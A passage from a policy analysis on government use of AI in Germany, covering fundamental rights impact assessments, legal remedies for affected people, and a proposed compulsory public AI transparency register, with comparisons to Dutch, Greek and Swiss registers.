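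The most practical objection to these assessments is the time they take. Skoric, at the University of Amsterdam, uses IAMA as the example and writes that manual assessments can take a lot of time and money if they include outside stakeholders and experts, and that institutions may lack the resources. By comparison, *Startklar für KI* (2026), a questionnaire from the IT-Planungsrat, which coordinates IT between Germany's federal and state governments, takes five to eight hours, and longer for some teams. It helps them find out whether an AI project is worthwhile, so an assessment of fundamental rights would take additional time. The forms also vary greatly in length. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, which combines the data protection and fundamental rights assessments, is 64 pages long.

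Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann propose a state-level support unit, for example an "AI task force", to help offices with assessments and write guidance. This makes sense because many municipalities buy the same products, and one unit could examine a product's general weaknesses for all of them. Article 27 also allows an authority to rely on earlier assessments in similar cases. Each office would still have to examine its own use, since a ranking that is harmless where places are plentiful can do damage where they are scarce. The Catalan data protection authority has released a free program that rates four risk indicators for each affected right, according to Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*. Such software may help, but offices would also need staff to gather the facts.

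There is little evidence from practice. For a student thesis at Leiden University, six Dutch government employees thought aloud while trying a web version of two parts of IAMA, then completed a questionnaire. Such a study can show whether officials find the tool usable, but not whether it leads them to change or abandon a harmful system. The Dutch government considers IAMA valuable for guiding discussions about human rights. It simplified the tool after feedback from users, which suggests that users found the first version cumbersome.

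Müller announced in *People must ensure that AI serves the people* that AlgorithmWatch's revised tool would also get a practical test, with two practitioners from public administration and a media company trying it in two real applications. *Using AI responsibly*, which presents the finished tool, reports no results from these trials. The best evidence would come from comparing systems before and after their assessments and counting how many the authorities changed or dropped.

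### Remedies for the people affected

An assessment cannot prevent every wrong decision, so AlgorithmWatch also wants the people affected to have the right to know that a system was involved, to receive an explanation of its result and to defend themselves through affordable and effective legal remedies. According to the 2021 text, accountability also includes compensation for harm, although no item in the second checklist covers paying it.

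The AI Act meets these demands in part. Article 85 allows people to complain to the market surveillance authority, and Article 86 entitles them to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them. Neither article provides for damages. In Germany, the social courts charge benefit claimants no court fees, so cost is not always the main obstacle. A jobseeker who suspects that the training ranking put her at a disadvantage as a single parent would find it harder to prove this than to pay for a case.

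Germany's General Equal Treatment Act covers employment and certain private contracts, such as many insurance policies and tenancies. It protects a woman who applies for a job at the employment office, but not one who applies there for a training place. If the act covered her application, she would only have to show signs of discrimination, and the office would then have to prove that it had not discriminated. Most single parents are women, so a published difference of 30 per cent against 15 could be such a sign. She could also claim compensation. The constitution and social law forbid the office to disadvantage her because of her sex, but they do not give her the same easier burden of proof or claim to compensation. Berlin closed this gap for its own authorities with a state law in 2020, but that law does not bind the Federal Employment Agency.

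## A compulsory public register of government AI

A jobseeker can use these remedies only if she knows that software was involved in the decision, and she usually has to ask to find out. Freedom of information laws often entitle her to an answer, but Botta points out that Bavaria and Lower Saxony have no such law. He wants the state to provide this information without being asked.

In May 2025 Vieth-Ditlmann and colleagues proposed a legally required transparency register in which every federal and state authority would list the AI systems it uses. Co-author Alina Lorenz worked out the technical concept and Botta the legal basis. The Volkswagen Foundation funded the project. According to *Concept for an AI transparency register for public administration developed*, a news item from FÖV Speyer, the research institute where Botta works, pioneers such as the Netherlands inspired the proposal.

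### What the existing databases leave out

The AI Act has its own public list, the EU database, which the 2024 text required the European Commission to set up by 2 August 2026. Providers enter their high-risk systems there. Public bodies add their own details, a link to the provider's entry, and summaries of the fundamental rights impact assessment and any data protection assessment.

The database covers high-risk systems in eight fields, including education, employment, essential benefits and policing. Much of what authorities do falls outside these fields. The European Parliament tried unsuccessfully to add AI that authorities use to establish facts and apply the law to a case. Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control are listed in a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read.

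Vieth-Ditlmann and colleagues call the required information rudimentary, but Botta, in his separate legal opinion, expects the database to make the administration's use of AI considerably more transparent, though less so than the Dutch register does.

An advisory centre in Germany's federal interior ministry set up the country's own catalogue, the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten (MaKI), or "marketplace of AI possibilities". Since early 2025 it has included what the ministry calls a transparency register. Entries are voluntary. Botta found 186 systems in it in the first half of 2025, while Vieth-Ditlmann and colleagues counted only 48 in productive use that April. If both figures describe the same list, about three quarters of the listed systems were not being used for an authority's actual work.

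Some descriptions merely repeated the project's title, and the risk classes came without explanation. State and local authorities were missing, although there had been plans since November 2024 to open the catalogue to them. Federal coverage may have been better than one would expect from a voluntary catalogue, since Botta puts the number of federal AI projects and applications at just over 200. The quality of the entries is a more serious weakness, because although an official looking for a chatbot to copy may find one in MaKI, a person whose application a system has processed learns very little.

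### What the register would contain

The authors want the register to include every AI system in live use, even a chatbot that gives out opening hours. They argue that low-risk systems can also affect how people deal with an authority, and that listing only dangerous systems would suggest that the administration uses no others. Systems would stay in the register after an authority switches them off, which would help people contest old decisions.

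Each entry would cover the institution, the system and its risks. The authority would explain in plain language what the system is for, what effect it has, what information it uses and how it works. It would also give the system's class under the AI Act, the risks it has identified, its measures against them, and the results of its impact assessments. The proposal leaves out technical details such as the size and quality of the training data, because these change often and would take a lot of work to keep up to date. A researcher investigating bias would need those details and would have to request them from the authority.

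For BAMF's dialect software, a shortened entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Institution | Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) |
| Purpose and effect | Recognises an asylum seeker's dialect to help establish identity and origin |
| Information used | A recording of the applicant's speech |
| Risk class | Probably high-risk, because the AI Act lists asylum |
| Identified risks | Wrong dialect, or wrong conclusion from dialect to country; BAMF to add error rates |
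| Measures against the risks | BAMF to add, for instance how staff check a result against other evidence |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | BAMF to add the result; under the AI Act alone, even the summary would go into the closed section |
| EU database entry | Not public: closed section for asylum |

An applicant's lawyer would look first at the error rates and the checks. BAMF might object that applicants could exploit any weakness it publishes. The paper's proposal would allow secrecy only case by case. An authority would have to justify it to the register's supervisor, who would report regularly on such decisions, and policing and border control would get no blanket exemption. BAMF would find it hard to justify withholding an error rate, because knowing it hardly helps anyone deceive the software. It would have a better case for withholding the speech features the software relies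 on.

Manufacturers may also want secrecy, and federal freedom of information law gives nobody access to business secrets without the owner's consent. Botta considers this stricter than the constitution requires, and the policy paper recommends weighing the interests in each case. He also advises authorities to prefer open-source software, partly for transparency.

The authority that coordinates the AI Act in Germany would run the register. This authority would be independent, check free-text entries by hand and receive corrections from users. An advisory board with members from the administration, research, civil society and business would help develop the register. If an office failed to correct a faulty entry within a reasonable time, the supervisor could impose sanctions, up to and including fines.

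A fine may achieve little, since it moves money from one public budget to another. German data protection law exempts authorities from such fines, but Botta reads the AI Act as not allowing Germany to do the same for breaches of the Act's registration duties. When EU institutions fail to register a system, their supervisor can also forbid them to use it, which an office that depends on the software would probably fear more than a fine.

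The authors expressly do not want to use the register to check whether a system is lawful or ethical, because the extra work would make it harder to keep the register clear. An authority could therefore register an unlawful system and still meet its duty, as long as it described the system accurately. Someone else, such as a court or a data protection authority, would have to act on the entry.

### Pilots and simple software

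The register would exclude research projects, test installations and pilots. The authors argue that systems in development change often or never go into use, so their entries would soon be out of date and clutter the register. They add that the AI Act generally applies only once a system is on the market or in service.

These reasons are good for a prototype running on invented data, but much weaker for the Bavarian police test, which used data about real people. Under the AI Act, Botta explains, providers who want to test certain high-risk systems under real-world conditions must register the test in the EU database, although the public can see the entry only if the provider agrees. A narrower exemption that still required authorities to register any trial that uses real people's data or influences real cases would serve the authors' aims better. This would add entries, possibly many if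 the proportions in MaKI are typical.

The authors also adopt the AI Act's definition of an AI system, so that entries match those in the EU database. They admit that the definition is unclear. It requires a system to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Botta thinks this covers every algorithmic system that produces outputs, though he cites a commentator who disagrees. According to the Act's recitals, the definition should not cover conventional software.

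If the narrower reading prevails, the register would not include a tool like Denmark's 225-hour calculator, even though an error in it cut many people's benefits. AlgorithmWatch wants authorities to assess rule-based systems too, so under that reading an authority could complete an assessment but have no register entry in which to publish it.

A 2023 government bill in the Swiss canton of Zurich would require each public body to list the algorithmic decision-making systems that can affect fundamental rights, whatever technology they use. This would include the Danish tool and omit the opening-hours chatbot. But officials would have to judge for themselves which systems affect fundamental rights, and an office that wanted to hide a system could deny that it has any such effect. The safest rule would cover all AI as well as any other software that helps decide individual cases, though this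 would add many entries for ordinary tax and pension programs.

### Registers in other countries

The Netherlands opened its central register at the end of 2022 in response to a scandal over childcare benefits. From 2013 a self-learning algorithm had rated recipients' risk of fraud and treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. Tens of thousands of repayment demands followed, most of them unjustified. The practice came to light only at the end of 2019, and the government later resigned over it.

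By 2024 the Dutch register held more than 900 algorithms, almost five times as many as MaKI a year later. The comparison somewhat overstates the Dutch lead, because the Dutch register is open to public bodies generally, while MaKI covered only federal ones. Authorities using the Dutch register can state a system's advantages and drawbacks, its legal basis and how staff check its results. Participation was voluntary, though the government planned to make it compulsory. A register can therefore grow without compulsion, but the Dutch figures don't indicate how many algorithms are missing. Authorities have the least reason to volunteer systems that might embarrass them.

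A legal duty does not guarantee an informative register. Greece has required public bodies to record their algorithms since 2022, but they have to hand over the record only on request. Appenzell Innerrhoden was the first Swiss canton with a public list, which started in 2024 with four systems and very little information about them. A compulsory German register could also remain incomplete, because a supervisor can easily correct a poor entry but may never hear of a system that nobody entered.

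Even a complete register may have few readers. Botta warns that too much information can overwhelm people, and the policy paper proposes monitoring visits, user satisfaction and feedback. Someone waiting for a decision on her benefits is unlikely to browse a national database, however well it works. Botta also regards labelling as part of transparency. A line in the official notice that names the system and links to its entry would reach her when she needs it, but the paper does not propose this.

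### Why the authors want to amend the constitution

The Federal Constitutional Court requires parliament to decide essential questions itself, especially where they concern fundamental rights. Botta thinks the register is such a question, because people cannot tell whether a system affects their rights without knowing that it exists. The constitutional freedom of information does not resolve this question, since it only protects access to sources already open to everyone. He also argues that parliament must decide matters of great importance to state and society. If either argument is right, ministries cannot create the register by agreement among themselves through the IT-Planungsrat.

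The Bundestag cannot create the whole register by ordinary law, because the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, separates federal from state administration. A federal law can bind federal authorities, but state authorities only where they carry out federal law. It could therefore require BAMF to register its dialect software, but it would not bind the Bavarian police when they act under Bavarian law.

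The federation and the states could close this gap with a treaty, which their parliaments would have to approve. But Botta argues that a federal supervisor with the power to fine state authorities would blatantly intrude on the states' sovereignty. A treaty would therefore require seventeen linked registers, one federal and one for each of the sixteen states, each with its own supervisor.

Vieth-Ditlmann and colleagues call this at best the second-best solution. They would prefer amending the Basic Law so that a single register and a single supervisor can cover all authorities. They see an opportunity in the 2025 coalition agreement, in which the CDU, CSU and SPD plan to change Article 91c so that the federation can regulate digital procedures and run IT systems for shared use.

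That may be too optimistic. An amendment needs two-thirds majorities in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments. The coalition's plan also concerns shared technology and standards, and states that welcome a common IT system may still refuse to let a federal body fine their police. But nobody can force a state to sign a treaty either, and each state that stayed out would leave a gap.

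The states do not have to wait for either solution. Schleswig-Holstein already requires its authorities to disclose the algorithms and data behind data-based information technology, unless privacy, other people's rights or the public interest prevent this. The authorities must also explain in generally understandable terms how the algorithm works. Other states could pass similar laws, though the results might differ from state to state.

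### EU law and the fear of a patchwork

The authors see no conflict between a German register and the AI Act. The EU has no general power over national administrative law and based the Act mainly on its power to regulate the internal market. Botta concludes that Germany may impose similar duties on the same authorities if it pursues a different aim, in this case an open administration, and if the register does not obstruct trade or make it harder to comply with the Act. He acknowledges that one legal scholar is more cautious and that another leaves the question open.

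Kilian Groß, who headed the European Commission's unit for AI policy, told the Bundestag hearing in May 2024 that the Act was comprehensive in principle and allowed further national measures only where it explicitly provided for them. But he added that member states may regulate how AI is used, provided they do not interfere with the sale of AI products. A register of the systems that authorities use would seem to meet that condition.

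At the same hearing, Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the German Startup Association asked the members of parliament to make little use of their leeway to set national rules. She said most founders aim for the European market from the start and are hindered by a patchwork of rules. Her warning concerned national rules on AI in general, whereas the register would bind authorities and would not regulate companies' products. Suppliers would still bear some of the burden, because an office that buys a system often cannot describe its workings or risks without the manufacturer's help. Seventeen registers with different questions would be particularly hard on a small company. Her objection is therefore stronger against the treaty than against the single register that the authors prefer.

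### From the 2024 hearing to the implementing act

Vieth-Ditlmann called for the register at the Bundestag hearing, a year before the policy paper. He told the committee that it should cover the entire public sector and give the people affected compulsory, meaningful information they could base complaints on. He also asked for an effective complaints procedure, supported by a wide range of advisory bodies, and for an independent advisory board to assist the supervisor.

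Lina Ehrig of the Federation of German Consumer Organisations also wanted an advisory board, as well as a central contact point that would stay responsible throughout a complaint, so that offices could not pass people back and forth. Groß left the member states to decide whether to have a national board.

The supervisor's powers over state authorities were also disputed. David Roth-Isigkeit, the law professor from Speyer, thought the federation could take over supervision of the AI Act without changing the constitution, because the Act mainly regulates providers. He said that his colleague Mario Martini favoured a treaty, and that they disagreed over whether a federal supervisor would also have to oversee AI in state authorities. Roth-Isigkeit's argument gives little support to the register, which is meant to record what authorities do.

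AlgorithmWatch listed its aims for the implementing act in the German parliament's public lobbying register (Lobbyregister des Bundestages, *KI-Verordnung Durchführungsgesetz*, 2024). It wanted an AI supervisory authority that people in Germany could easily reach, and a national ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces. A ministerial draft was ready by autumn 2025, when Braun, Iglesias Keller and colleagues commented on it for the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin centre for research on digital society (*Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*, 2025).

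The draft makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications and energy networks, the main supervisor, so most complaints under Article 85 of the AI Act would go to one federal body. This comes close to what AlgorithmWatch had asked for. The draft does not set up a transparency register for the administration, but the Bundestag could use such an act to make federal authorities, including BAMF, publish their systems without first amending the Basic Law. Sombetzki represented AlgorithmWatch as an expert at the committee's hearing on the government's bill on 23 March 2026.
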